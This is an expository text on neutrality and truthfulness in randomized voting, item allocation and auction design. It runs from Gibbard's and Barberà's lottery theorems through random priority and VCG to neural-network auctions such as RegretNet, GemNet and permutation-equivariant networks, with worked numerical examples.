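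The lottery can still waste value. Suppose agent 1 values a and b at 10 each and the other two goods at 1 each, while agent 2 has the opposite values. Each agent values the two goods they want at 20 in total, and the lottery gives them those goods when a and b are in different pairs. When a and b form a pair, which happens with probability 1/3, each agent gets one good of each kind, for a total value of 11. Each agent's expected value is therefore 17.

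### Voting by lottery

With three or more candidates, a deterministic voting rule that is truthful and neutral must be a dictatorship. One truthful rule that is not neutral holds a majority vote between candidates a and b and ignores the other candidates. Averaging this rule over labels gives *majority on a random pair*, which draws two candidates at random and elects whichever the majority prefers. With an odd number of voters, this lottery is truthful and neutral and treats all voters equally. With an even number, a coin flip can settle ties.

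A voter's ranking does not fully determine their preferences over lotteries. A voter who ranks a, b, c may or may not prefer a certain win for b to an equal chance of all three. The usual requirement is that voting honestly gives the voter at least as much expected utility as any lie, for every utility function that fits their ranking. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, call this *strong strategyproofness*. In other words, no lie can raise the chance of getting the voter's favourite, or one of their top two, or one of their top three, and so on.

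Every lottery over truthful rules is strongly strategyproof, but the converse is false. Suppose a fair coin picks either the first or the second choice on voter 1's ballot. Voter 1 does best to list their true top two, but if they learned that the coin had picked the second choice, they would move their favourite into second place. Averaging a truthful rule over labels gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty remains best even for a voter who knows the draw.

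Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that every strongly strategyproof voting lottery is a mixture of rules in which only one voter's ballot matters and rules in which only two candidates can win. A lottery is *ex-post efficient* if it never elects a candidate when all voters prefer the same other candidate. With three or more candidates and strict rankings, the only strongly strategyproof lotteries that meet this condition are *random dictatorships*, which draw one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and elect that voter's favourite. If the rule must also treat voters equally, each has the same chance of being drawn. Gibbard did not assume neutrality, but every random dictatorship is neutral.

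The economist Salvador Barberà described in 1979 all the strongly strategyproof lotteries that are both anonymous and neutral. They are mixtures of two families:

- **Positions.** Draw a voter at random, then draw a position on that voter's ballot, where higher positions are at least as likely as lower ones. Random dictatorship always draws the first position.
- **Pairs.** Draw two candidates at random and elect one of them with a probability that depends on how many voters prefer them, and never falls as that number grows. Majority on a random pair is one example.

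Each family has a weakness, which two elections with 100 voters illustrate:

| Ballots | Random dictatorship | Majority on a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 voters report a, b, c | a wins | a wins with probability 2/3, b with 1/3 |
| 49 report a, b, c; 49 report c, b, a; 2 report b, a, c | a 49%, b 2%, c 49% | b wins with probability 2/3, a with 1/3 |

Random dictatorship respects unanimity, but it almost never elects the compromise candidate b, who beats both rivals by 51 votes to 49. A majority vote between two randomly drawn candidates usually elects b in that election, but it may also elect b in an election where everyone prefers a to b. With m candidates, this rule elects a Condorcet winner with probability 2/m, the chance that the draw includes them. Brandt and Lederer report that no strongly strategyproof lottery can guarantee a higher probability.

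### Random priority

*Random priority*, also called random serial dictatorship, is the counterpart of random dictatorship for allocating items. It draws an order of the agents at random and lets them choose in turn. It is truthful, neutral and anonymous, and every outcome it can produce is Pareto efficient. Basteck (2025, *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*) notes that Amsterdam uses it to assign students to secondary schools.

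Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, and independently Knuth, proved that averaging top trading cycles over labels also gives random priority. Since each agent starts with one item, shuffling the items' names is equivalent to assigning the starting items at random. For example, suppose agent 1 reports b, a, c and agents 2 and 3 report a, b, c. Under either procedure, agent 1 gets b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. Agents 2 and 3 each get a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3.

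Other rules still favour some agents after averaging over labels. In one hierarchical exchange rule, agent 1 owns a and b, agent 2 owns c, and agent 3 inherits what agent 1 leaves. If all three agents report the same ranking, averaging over labels gives agent 1 the best item with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 1/3, while agent 3 never gets it. The lottery is neutral but not anonymous. If the designer also shuffles the agents' roles, their chances become equal. Sophie Bade proved in 2020 that shuffling the roles in any truthful, non-bossy and efficient deterministic rule yields random priority.

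### When everyone would prefer a different lottery

Random priority can leave all the agents worse off than another lottery would, even though each of its outcomes is efficient. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin showed this in 2001 with four agents and four items. Agents 1 and 2 report the ranking a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 report b, a, d, c.

Agent 1 gets a by choosing first, or by choosing second after agent 3 or agent 4, who takes b. The probability is 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. If agent 1 chooses second after agent 2, agent 1 gets b, which has probability 1/12. The first two agents always take a and b, and similar reasoning about the last two gives the chances for c and d:

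| | Best item | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| A better lottery | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

All four agents have these same chances of getting their first, second, third and fourth choices. The better lottery flips one coin: on heads, agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 get a, c, b and d respectively, and on tails they get c, a, d and b. Every agent prefers this lottery, whatever their exact utilities, because it moves probability only from worse items to better ones.

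The inefficiency comes from combining the outcomes. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, agent 2 takes b, and in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, agent 4 takes a. Before the draw, agent 2 would trade a chance of b for an equal chance of a, and agent 4 would do the reverse. After either order is drawn, they cannot trade, because only one of them has a or b.

A lottery is *ordinally efficient* if no other lottery improves on it in this way. According to *A Comment on the Averseness of Random Serial Dictatorship to Stochastic Dominance* (2016), whenever some lottery over efficient assignments is ordinally inefficient, random priority is too. This is because random priority gives every efficient assignment some chance, so any beneficial trade between those assignments remains possible.

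Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *probabilistic serial* rule avoids the problem. It treats each item as a cake made of probability. All agents eat at the same speed, each from their favourite remaining cake, and an agent's share of a cake is their chance of getting that item. In the four-agent example, agents 1 and 2 each eat half of item a and then half of item c, which gives the better lottery.

But the rule is not strongly strategyproof. Suppose there are three items, agents 1 and 2 report a, b, c, and agent 3 reports b, c, a. Agent 1 gets a with probability 1/2 and b with probability 1/6. If agent 1 reports b, a, c instead, it gets b with probability 1/2 and a with probability 1/4. If agent 1's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0, the lie raises its expected utility from 6.5 to 7.

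Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents and as many items, no lottery rule is strongly strategyproof, ordinally efficient and *symmetric*, meaning that agents with the same report have the same chances. The result does not assume neutrality, so giving it up would not make these three properties compatible.

A proof in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (Mennle and Seuken, 2020) moves between preference profiles. If all four agents report a, b, c, d, each gets each item with probability 1/4. Suppose agent 4 then swaps c and d. Truthfulness keeps agent 4's chances of a and b at 1/4, because swapping two neighbouring items must not change an agent's chances of any other item. Efficiency leaves agent 4 no chance of c, because the other agents would trade their chances of d for it. So agent 4 gets d with probability 1/2.

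Steps like these lead to a contradiction. When agents 1 and 2 report a, b, c, d, agent 3 reports a, b, d, c, and agent 4 reports a, d, b, c, agent 3 must get c with probability 1/6. If agent 3 then swaps a and b, a different chain of steps limits that probability to at most 1/12. But the swap does not involve c, so the two probabilities should be equal.

Requiring more fairness reduces efficiency further. A lottery is *envy-free* if each agent finds their own chances at least as good as anyone else's, whatever their utilities. In *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation*, Shende and Purohit (2020) prove that no strongly strategyproof and envy-free rule can always give all agents their favourites when those favourites differ. They describe neutral rules that start from equal chances and let each pair of agents exchange probability according to how they rank each item.

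For three agents, one such rule gives an agent who ranks an item r-th the probability 1/3 + (S − 3r)/12 of receiving it, where S is the sum of the ranks the three agents give that item. Suppose the agents report the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Every item then has S = 6, so each agent gets their favourite with probability 7/12, their second choice with probability 1/3 and their last with probability 1/12. Random priority would give everyone their favourite for certain.

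### Impossibilities that assume neutrality

Some impossibility theorems for lotteries assume neutrality, and averaging over relabelings of the alternatives cannot show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the theorems also use conditions that averaging may not preserve. Two such conditions are ordinal efficiency and *weak strategyproofness*, which counts a lie as a manipulation only if it helps the voter under every utility function that fits their ranking.

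A mixture of weakly strategyproof rules may not be weakly strategyproof. Suppose a voter ranks a first, b second and c third. Under one rule, an honest vote always elects b, and a lie elects a or c with a 50% chance each. Under a second rule, an honest vote elects a with a 40% chance and c with a 60% chance, and the same lie always elects b. Under either rule alone, whether the lie helps depends on how much the voter likes b. But if a fair coin flip decides which rule is used, the lie raises the chance of a from 20% to 25% and lowers the chance of c from 30% to 25%, which is better for every voter with this ranking.

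In *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues prove that when voters may be indifferent between candidates, and there are at least four of each, no anonymous and neutral voting lottery is both ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof. Random dictatorship meets all four conditions when rankings are strict. With ties, the randomly chosen voter may have several favourites, and the usual extension lets a second voter choose among them, then a third, and so on.

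That extension is inefficient in the following example, where brackets mark ties:

- Voter 1: {a, c}, {b, d}
- Voter 2: {b, d}, {a, c}
- Voter 3: {a, d}, b, c
- Voter 4: {b, c}, a, d

It elects a and b with probability 7/24 each, and c and d with 5/24 each. Electing a and b with probability 1/2 each would be just as good for voters 1 and 2 and better for voters 3 and 4.

The proof began as a computer search, and symmetry made the search manageable. With four candidates there are 75 rankings that allow ties, so four voters have 75⁴ = 31,640,625 profiles. Under an anonymous and neutral rule, the lottery at one profile determines the lottery at every profile that differs only in the names of voters and candidates. Four voters and four candidates can each be renamed in 24 ways, so most profiles belong to groups of 576. This leaves 60,865 profiles to consider. (Anonymity alone would leave 1,426,425.)

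Symmetry also restricts the lottery within a single profile. In the example, swapping a with b and c with d turns voter 1's ballot into voter 2's and voter 3's into voter 4's. An anonymous and neutral lottery must therefore give a and b the same probability, and it must also give c and d the same probability.

Even then, the full search was too large. Brandl and colleagues started from this example and added only profiles reachable through a few small changes to the ballots. A solver for logical and arithmetical constraints found a contradiction involving 47 profiles, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked it. Brandt and Lederer later found a proof with 13 profiles that takes less than two pages.

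Brandl and colleagues say it is open whether this theorem needs neutrality, though their proof uses only part of the condition. Anonymity is needed, because a serial dictatorship meets the other three conditions.

Mennle and Seuken's second theorem, which concerns items, also assumes neutrality. They split strong strategyproofness into three requirements on an agent who swaps two neighbouring items in their report:

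- The item that moves up becomes more likely and the item that moves down less likely, or nothing changes for the agent.
- The agent's chances of items above the two stay the same.
- The agent's chances of items below the two stay the same.

Strategyproofness is equivalent to the combination of swap monotonicity, upper invariance and lower invariance. The probabilistic serial rule meets the first two requirements and is also ordinally efficient, anonymous, neutral and non-bossy. Mennle and Seuken proved that, with at least four agents and an equal number of items, no rule with those other four properties can be both swap monotonic and lower invariant.

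Their proof uses neutrality in Bogomolnaia and Moulin's four-agent example. If we swap a with b and c with d, and exchange agents 1 and 2 with agents 3 and 4, the profile stays the same. Agent 1's chance of d must therefore equal agent 3's chance of c. If both chances were positive, the two agents would trade, so both are zero. The same reasoning applies to agent 1's chance of b and agent 3's chance of a, which leaves only the better lottery. Mennle and Seuken do not say whether the theorem would hold without neutrality. It would hold without neutrality if the second requirement were added, because Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem would then apply.

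### Weaker forms of truthfulness

If a designer accepts weak strategyproofness and rankings are strict, many more neutral lotteries are available. Brandt and Lederer show that each candidate's chance can be proportional to a power of its number of first places. Suppose a, b and c have 50, 40 and 10 first places. The first power is random dictatorship, which gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Squaring the numbers gives about 60%, 38% and 2%, and higher powers approach plurality.

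Another weakly strategyproof lottery elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every candidate the same chance. Some voters may still want to give up a certain win for their second choice to gamble on a majority cycle, as under the lottery that Dasgupta and Maskin propose. Weak strategyproofness does not count this as a manipulation, because a voter with the same ranking who likes their first two choices almost equally would be worse off taking the same gamble. The guarantee is therefore too weak for designers who expect voters to take such gambles.

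*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) uses a condition between the two extremes, which requires only that voters with certain utility functions have no reason to lie. One of the neutral and anonymous rules in the paper elects any candidate whom all but k voters rank first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Suppose there are 100 voters, k = 1, and 98 voters rank b first. One of the other two ranks a, b, c in that order, and the other ranks c first. If the first of these two also puts b first, b wins for certain, so that voter gives up a 1% chance of a to avoid a 1% chance of c. The voter has no reason to lie if they prefer a to b by at least as much as b to c. For general k, the utility gap between the voter's first and second choices must be at least k times the gap between their second and last.

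This approach does not work for majority rule. Lederer proves that with four or more candidates, no lottery rule can be truthful and always elect the Condorcet winner. This holds even if truthfulness is required for only one utility function per ranking, provided these functions differ only in the candidates' names. The proof does not assume neutrality.

Some papers assume neutrality only for convenience. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) adds anonymity and neutrality "for simplicity" when there are four or more voters, since under these assumptions only the number of voters with each set of favourites matters.

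### How special random priority is

When agents prefer every item to nothing, random priority is the only strongly strategyproof lottery that is symmetric and produces only efficient outcomes if there are at most three agents, or exactly four agents and four items. In every other case there are alternatives. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) settled this long-open question. Earlier versions of *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023) had reported a computer proof of uniqueness for up to five agents, but Christian Basteck and Lars Ehlers then found another rule with these properties for five agents and five items. Their rule is also anonymous and neutral, so adding those conditions does not make random priority unique.

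The simplest alternative has four students and two rooms, so two students get nothing. If two students prefer room a and two prefer room b, draw one student from each pair and give both their favourite. In all other cases, use random priority. Every student gets a room with probability 1/2 whatever they report, so a lie can only change which room it is:

| Other students who prefer the same room | Chance of the preferred room if honest | If the student reports the other room |
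|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Two | 1/3 | 0 |
| Three | 1/4 | 0 |

When the students split two against two, random priority gives each only a 5/12 chance of their preferred room. This rule is therefore truthful, neutral and anonymous, and sometimes better for everyone than random priority.

With two rooms, Ben Zaquen and Holzman also measure how much choice of rule each condition leaves. Specifying a truthful, symmetric and efficient rule for n ≥ 4 students takes 2ⁿ − 2n − 2 independent numbers. Adding anonymity reduces this to n − 3, and adding neutrality as well roughly halves that. For ten students, the counts are 1,002, 7 and 4.

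Basteck instead strengthens truthfulness to *probabilistic monotonicity*, which extends the monotonicity in the proof of Svensson's theorem to lotteries. It requires that an assignment not become less likely when agents change their rankings, as long as no agent moves an item from below the one they receive in that assignment to above it. Random priority is the only symmetric rule that meets this condition and produces only efficient outcomes.

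The four-student rule violates the condition. Suppose students 1, 2 and 3 prefer a and student 4 prefers b. With probability 1/12, students 1 and 2 are first and second in the order, so student 1 gets a and student 2 gets b. If student 3 switches to preferring b, that assignment becomes impossible, because the rule gives b to student 3 or student 4. Yet student 3 gets no room in that assignment and still ranks having no room below both rooms.

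Neither Basteck nor Bogomolnaia and Moulin assume neutrality. Symmetry between agents already excludes the ownership rules that neutrality excludes in Svensson's theorem, and random priority is also neutral.

Random priority can also waste items when agents may refuse some of them. No single outcome is wasteful, but the lottery as a whole can be. Suppose agent 1 accepts only a and c, agent 2 only b and c, and agents 3 and 4 only b and a, each in that order of preference. If agents 1 and 2 choose first, which happens with probability 1/6, they take a and b, and nobody takes c. Agent 1 gets nothing in four other orders, such as 4, 3, 2, 1, which also have a total probability of 1/6. Agent 1 would accept c in those orders, but agent 2 has already taken it.

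Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, prove that any strongly strategyproof rule that produces only efficient outcomes and treats agents with the same report equally must sometimes waste items. At some profile, an agent and an item they would accept are each left unassigned with probability at least 1/6. For three items or four agents, random priority never does worse than that.

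## Payments and auctions: where neutrality costs little

Lotteries make truthful rules neutral by leaving part of the decision to chance. Payments can often achieve this without chance, because an agent who has to pay for influence has less reason to exaggerate. Suppose that agents have *quasi-linear* preferences, meaning that each can put a money value on every outcome and wants to maximize that value minus their payment.

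### Paying for the harm to others

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* mechanism, or VCG, takes its name from the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It has two steps:

1. Choose the outcome with the highest total reported value.
2. Charge each agent the loss they cause the others. This is the highest total value the others could have had without that agent, minus the total value they get from the chosen outcome.

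Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can elect the compromise b here and be truthful and neutral. VCG can, if the voters value the candidates as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 10 |

Candidate b wins. Without voter 1, c would have won. Voter 2 values c at 10 and b at 8, so voter 1 pays 2. By the same calculation, voter 2 pays 2.

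The agent's value minus payment is W − H, where W is the total value of the chosen outcome and H is the total value the others could have had without the agent. The agent's report cannot change H, and an honest report makes the rule choose the outcome with the highest W, so honesty is best.

VCG is also neutral, because it only adds up reported values. If everyone renames the candidates, the totals move with the names and the payments stay the same. The exception is a tie, which a deterministic rule may have to break by name. But every agent's utility is W − H whichever tied outcome wins, so all agents are indifferent between the tied outcomes. Suppose voter 1 values x at 10 and y at 0, and voter 2 has the opposite values. Whoever gets their favourite pays 10, the other pays nothing, and both have utility 0. When voters could only submit rankings, the same tie left one of them worse off than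 the other.

The money has to leave the group. If voter 1 received voter 2's payment in the first example, voter 1 could gain by reporting a value of 11 for a. Candidate b would still win, but voter 2 would pay 3 instead of 2. The mechanism also measures harm in money, so it gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more.

### Roberts's theorem

In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts described all the truthful deterministic rules with payments, for the case where agents may attach any values to the outcomes. If the rule can choose at least three outcomes, it must choose an outcome a that maximises

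λ₁v₁(a) + λ₂v₂(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) − κ(a),

where vᵢ(a) is agent i's value for a. The designer fixes the weights λᵢ, which are zero or more and not all zero, and a constant κ(a) for each outcome. VCG has equal weights and no constants, and a dictatorship puts all the weight on one agent. The theorem is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for settings with money, and it leaves far more rules than dictatorships.

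Neutrality makes all the constants equal, so they no longer affect the choice. Suppose a city planner must build an opera house, a school or a park, and subtracts 5 from the school's total. Two residents each value the school at 10, the opera house at 9 and the park at 0. The opera house wins by 18 to 15. If the residents swap the names "school" and "opera house" in their reports, a neutral rule would have to choose the school, but the opera house still wins, by 20 to 13. A similar example exists for any two unequal constants, if the residents' values are close enough.

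If the school really costs 5 more to build, the planner has a good reason for the constant and can treat the costs as part of the input, like the record of tenancies in a college.

Neutrality allows agents to have different weights, but anonymity requires equal weights, since otherwise exchanging two agents' reports could change the outcome. So with unrestricted values and at least three outcomes, maximising total value is the only choice rule that is deterministic, truthful, neutral and anonymous, ties aside. Without payments, no rule with three or more candidates has all four properties.

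*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* also shows that neutrality extends the theorem to domains where values must lie between 0 and 1. Every truthful and neutral rule on such a domain maximises a weighted sum of values. Without neutrality, some truthful rules do not fit Roberts's formula. In one example with two agents and three outcomes, a, b and c, the rule chooses c whenever agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b and agent 2 values c at least 0.5 less than b. Otherwise it maximises total value after subtracting 1.5 from a's total. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, but it is not neutral. If agent 1 values b at 0.1 and c at 0.7, and agent 2 values b at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the rule chooses c, although c has a total value of 0.8 and b has a total of 1.0.

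The proof uses neutrality from the start. Under a truthful and neutral rule, whether one outcome beats another depends only on the values the agents attach to the two outcomes, so the rule ranks lists of values, with one value per agent. A list ranks higher if every value in it is higher, the order of two lists stays the same if we add the same amounts to both, and the ranking has no sudden jumps. Any ranking with these properties compares weighted sums.

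Roberts's theorem does not cover auctions, in which each bidder cares only about the items they win. Truthful auctions therefore need not be affine maximizers, and a seller who wants revenue has reason to use other forms.

### When a seller wants revenue

VCG maximises total value but may raise no revenue. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) gives the example of a seller with a Picasso and a Dalí, and two bidders, one who wants only the Picasso and one who wants only the Dalí. If each bidder values their favourite painting at 10, VCG gives both the painting they want and charges them nothing, because neither takes anything the other wants. If the seller instead auctions the paintings as a bundle and charges the winner the loser's bid, the revenue is 10. The bundle auction is truthful and neutral, but it gives the winner a painting they have no use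 for.

To define the revenue-maximizing auction, we need to assume that the seller knows how likely different values are. The distribution of values is *item-symmetric* if exchanging the values of any two items leaves the probabilities unchanged. The items' values need not be independent of each other. Daskalakis and Weinberg imagine a seller with equal numbers of caps for four baseball teams. Each bidder supports one team and wants only its caps, but the seller doesn't know which team. If all four teams have equally many and equally keen fans, the distribution is item-symmetric.

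Daskalakis and Weinberg proved that for any item-symmetric distribution, the seller can turn any truthful auction into a neutral one with the same expected revenue. Averaging over the item labels keeps the auction truthful, and it keeps the revenue because the renamed values are exactly as likely as the original ones. So if some auction is optimal, some neutral auction is too. The same holds for anonymity when the bidders' values all come from the same distribution, and the theorem also covers bidders with limited budgets. If a seller has caps and jerseys, the theorem gives a category-wise version of neutrality, in which only items of the same kind are interchangeable.

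Neutrality also makes the best auction easier to compute. If one bidder values each of 20 items at either 5 or 10, there are 1,048,576 possible lists of values. In a neutral auction, only the number of items worth 10 matters, so there are only 21 cases to consider.

In a neutral auction for an item-symmetric distribution, a bidder who values one item more than another is at least as likely to receive it, averaged over the other bidders' values. Otherwise the bidder could gain by exchanging the two values in their report, which would exchange their chances of receiving the items and leave their expected payment unchanged. Daskalakis and Weinberg use this property to greatly reduce the number of lies that a computer has to check.

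### One buyer and two items

Suppose one buyer values each of two items independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and values both together at the sum. The seller offers a menu of prices, and the buyer takes the option that leaves them best off. Three menus give the following average revenue:

| Menu | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Each item for 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Both items together for 0.816, nothing sold separately | 0.544 |
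| One item for 0.667, or both for 0.862 | 0.549 |

Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent showed in 2006 that the last menu is optimal. All three menus treat the items alike, so neutrality costs the seller nothing. If the seller instead charged 0.40 for one item and 0.60 for the other, the average revenue would be 0.480. Tossing a coin to decide which item gets which price would make this menu neutral without changing the average revenue.

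In other cases the seller needs the coin. Daskalakis and Weinberg consider a buyer who wants only one of two items and values each at 4 or 5, with equal probability and independently. If both items cost 4, the seller always earns 4. If both cost 5, the buyer pays 5 three times out of four, and the average is 3.75. The seller does better by charging 4 for one item and 5 for the other:

| Buyer's values for items 1 and 2 | Item 1 costs 4, item 2 costs 5 | Item 1 costs 5, item 2 costs 4 | A coin decides |
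|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Item 1 for 4 | Item 2 for 4 | Either item with equal chances, for 4 |
| 5 and 4 | Item 1 for 4 | Item 1 for 5 | Item 1, for 4.50 on average |
| 4 and 5 | Item 2 for 5 | Item 2 for 4 | Item 2, for 4.50 on average |
| 5 and 5 | Item 1 for 4 | Item 2 for 4 | Either item with equal chances, for 4 |
| Average revenue | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The table assumes that a buyer who is indifferent takes the more expensive item, which the seller can ensure with a discount of a cent or two. The last column is equivalent to a menu that offers either item for 4.50 or a fair lottery between them for 4. This menu is neutral and earns as much as the best fixed prices.

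Without lotteries, a seller who treats the items alike must price them equally and can earn at most 4, about 6% less. Daskalakis and Weinberg point out that their theorem, which holds for auctions that may use lotteries, fails for the best deterministic ones.

Neutrality can also cost revenue when the items' values are distributed differently. Suppose a buyer wants either a postcard, worth 1 to them, or a painting, worth 10, and the seller considers both equally likely. Prices of 1 and 10 bring in 5.50 on average. A neutral seller has to offer both on the same terms and can do no better than charging 10 for either, which brings in 5 on average. Lotteries do not help, because any lottery offered for the postcard must also be offered for the painting at the same price. But some sellers lose nothing even when the items differ. Selling only the bundle is neutral, and Rahme, Jelassi and colleagues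 (2021), in *A Permutation-Equivariant Neural Network Architecture For Auction Design*, note that it is often optimal for items with different distributions.

### Auctions that a neural network learns

Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item in 1981. With several items and several bidders, researchers know the revenue-maximizing truthful auction exactly only in very special cases, such as two items that each bidder values at one of two amounts. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the best auctions may need large menus or delicate lotteries. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to find good auctions.

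RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the standard example. The network receives a table of bids, with a row for each bidder and a column for each item. It returns each bidder's chance of getting each item, and what each bidder pays. Training rewards revenue and penalises *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by lying when the others' bids stay fixed. If v is the bidder's true list of values, then

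regret = (highest utility from any report) − (utility from reporting v).

An auction is truthful exactly when every bidder's regret is zero at every profile. Training only pushes the average regret over sampled profiles towards zero, so the trained auction is approximately truthful.

An ordinary neural network does not necessarily treat all bidders alike or all items alike, even if the training data do. Rahme and colleagues tested this by training RegretNet on 500,000 profiles of four bidders and five items, with all values drawn from the same uniform distribution. For each test profile, they rearranged the bidders and items in all 4! × 5! = 2,880 ways and compared the highest revenue with the lowest. The difference was mostly between 3.8% and 15% of the estimated optimal revenue.

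This spread combines failures of anonymity and neutrality, because the rearrangements covered bidders as well as items. All the rearrangements are equally likely and the network's average revenue was close to the best known, so the spread doesn't mean that the seller lost up to 15%. The seller would lose revenue if bidders could choose their order in the table. With ten items and six bidders who cooperated to choose the worst order for the seller, revenue fell by more than 8%.

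Rahme and colleagues built a *permutation-equivariant* network, which is neutral and anonymous by design. Each layer computes a new entry for bidder i and item j from the old entry, the averages of its row and column, and the average of the whole table. The weights are the same for every i and j, so rearranging the bids rearranges the results in the same way. The network needed less data than RegretNet. After training on only 20 profiles with two bidders and two items, it did well on new profiles, while RegretNet did not. Because the number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the table, a network trained on one buyer and five items also worked for two to ten items, but it did not adapt well to a different number of bidders.

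### Why averaging never raises regret

*Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the distribution of values is symmetric, averaging any auction over renamings leaves its expected revenue unchanged and never raises its expected regret. This extends the case for averaging from truthful rules to nearly truthful ones.

A bidder must choose one lie before the draw, so their best expected gain cannot exceed the average gain from the best lie against each draw. Suppose a fair coin decides between two renamings. One lie gains the bidder 2 after heads and loses them 1 after tails, and another lie does the opposite. Either lie gains 0.50 on average, whereas a bidder who knew the result of the toss could always gain 2. This benefit depends on keeping the draw secret, which is unnecessary for a rule that is exactly truthful.

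Qin and colleagues trained RegretNet in the ordinary way and then averaged the finished auction over all rearrangements of bidders and items. The values were uniform between 0 and 1:

| Bidders and items | Revenue, before and after | Regret before | Regret after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders, 1 item | 0.535 | 0.000183 | 0.000133 |
| 5 bidders, 1 item | 0.658 | 0.000159 | 0.000065 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.562 | 0.00061 | 0.00052 |
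| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.870 | 0.00070 | 0.00054 |

Regret fell in every case but never reached zero. For one bidder and two items, a regret that looks negligible was enough to raise revenue to 0.562, more than 2% above 0.549, the most that any truthful auction can earn. A result of Daskalakis and Weinberg suggests why. Their method removes a small incentive ε to lie from an auction, but loses revenue on the order of √ε. It meets a weaker standard of truthfulness, in which honesty has to be best only on average over the others' values. When ε is 0.0006, √ε is about 0.024, which is forty times larger.

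### How far to trust small regrets

Regret is also hard to measure, because doing so requires finding the best lie. A weak search misses it and makes the auction look more truthful than it is. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that designers had used very different searches. The search for RegretNet started from 1,000 random lies and improved each in 2,000 steps, while the search for a later model, RegretFormer, started from a single lie.

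You and colleagues first look for the best lie about each item separately, which is quick, and then start the full search from those lies. The gain from the best lie about one item can never exceed the true regret, so it also serves as a check on reported figures. The model ALGnet failed this check with three bidders and ten items. Its reported regret was 0.00156, but lies about single items already gained 0.00217. The better search gave these results for the same setting:

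| Model | Reported regret | Regret after a better search |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

RegretFormer is permutation-equivariant by design, yet its regret was about 70 times the reported value, so treating all bidders alike and all items alike does not make a learned auction truthful. The theorem of Qin and colleagues compares an auction with its own average but does not establish how truthful that average is.

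### Learned auctions that are exactly truthful

More recent work eliminates regret by learning menus. An auction is truthful exactly when each bidder faces a menu that does not depend on their own bid and receives their favourite option from it. With one bidder, a network can learn the options and prices, but with several bidders, two may choose the same item.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solved this problem for several bidders and items. Its network produces a menu for each bidder from the others' bids, and training penalises menus that lead two bidders to the same item. After training, an optimisation program adjusts the prices. If bidder 1 takes the car and bidder 2 would choose the car and the piano together, the program changes bidder 2's prices until the piano alone is the better choice. It does this on a grid of possible values, with a margin large enough to cover the values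 in between. The adjustment is always possible because the program can raise prices until a bidder prefers to buy nothing. The adjusted prices still depend only on the others' bids, so no bidder can gain by lying.

An older method also guarantees truthfulness, by training only the weights and constants in Roberts's formula. An item-neutral version can still give different constants to allocations that renaming the items cannot turn into each other, such as selling one item and selling two. But the method excludes other kinds of truthful auction, and Wang and colleagues report that GemNet earned more revenue than this method did in every setting they tried, with up to eight bidders and ten items. GemNet earned slightly less than RegretNet, which does not have to be exactly truthful.

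Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, measured how much better a truthful auction could be. They put the possible values on a grid and give every possible lie a weight of zero or more. If the weights balance, so that as much flows into each list of values as out of it, the payments cancel from the calculation and an upper limit on revenue remains. A neural network searches for the weights that give the lowest limit, and a final step extends the limit from the grid to all values between 0 and 1:

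| Bidders and items, uniform values | GemNet's revenue | Limit for any truthful auction | Largest possible shortfall | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.876 | 0.892 | 1.8% | 0.908 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 1.079 | 1.120 | 3.7% | 1.111 |

With two bidders, RegretNet's revenue is above the limit, so no truthful auction can match it. Qin and colleagues built the averaging into RegretNet's training and obtained revenue of 0.913 in this setting, with a regret of only 0.00067. That revenue is also above the limit. With three bidders, RegretNet's revenue is below the limit, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a truthful auction could earn as much.

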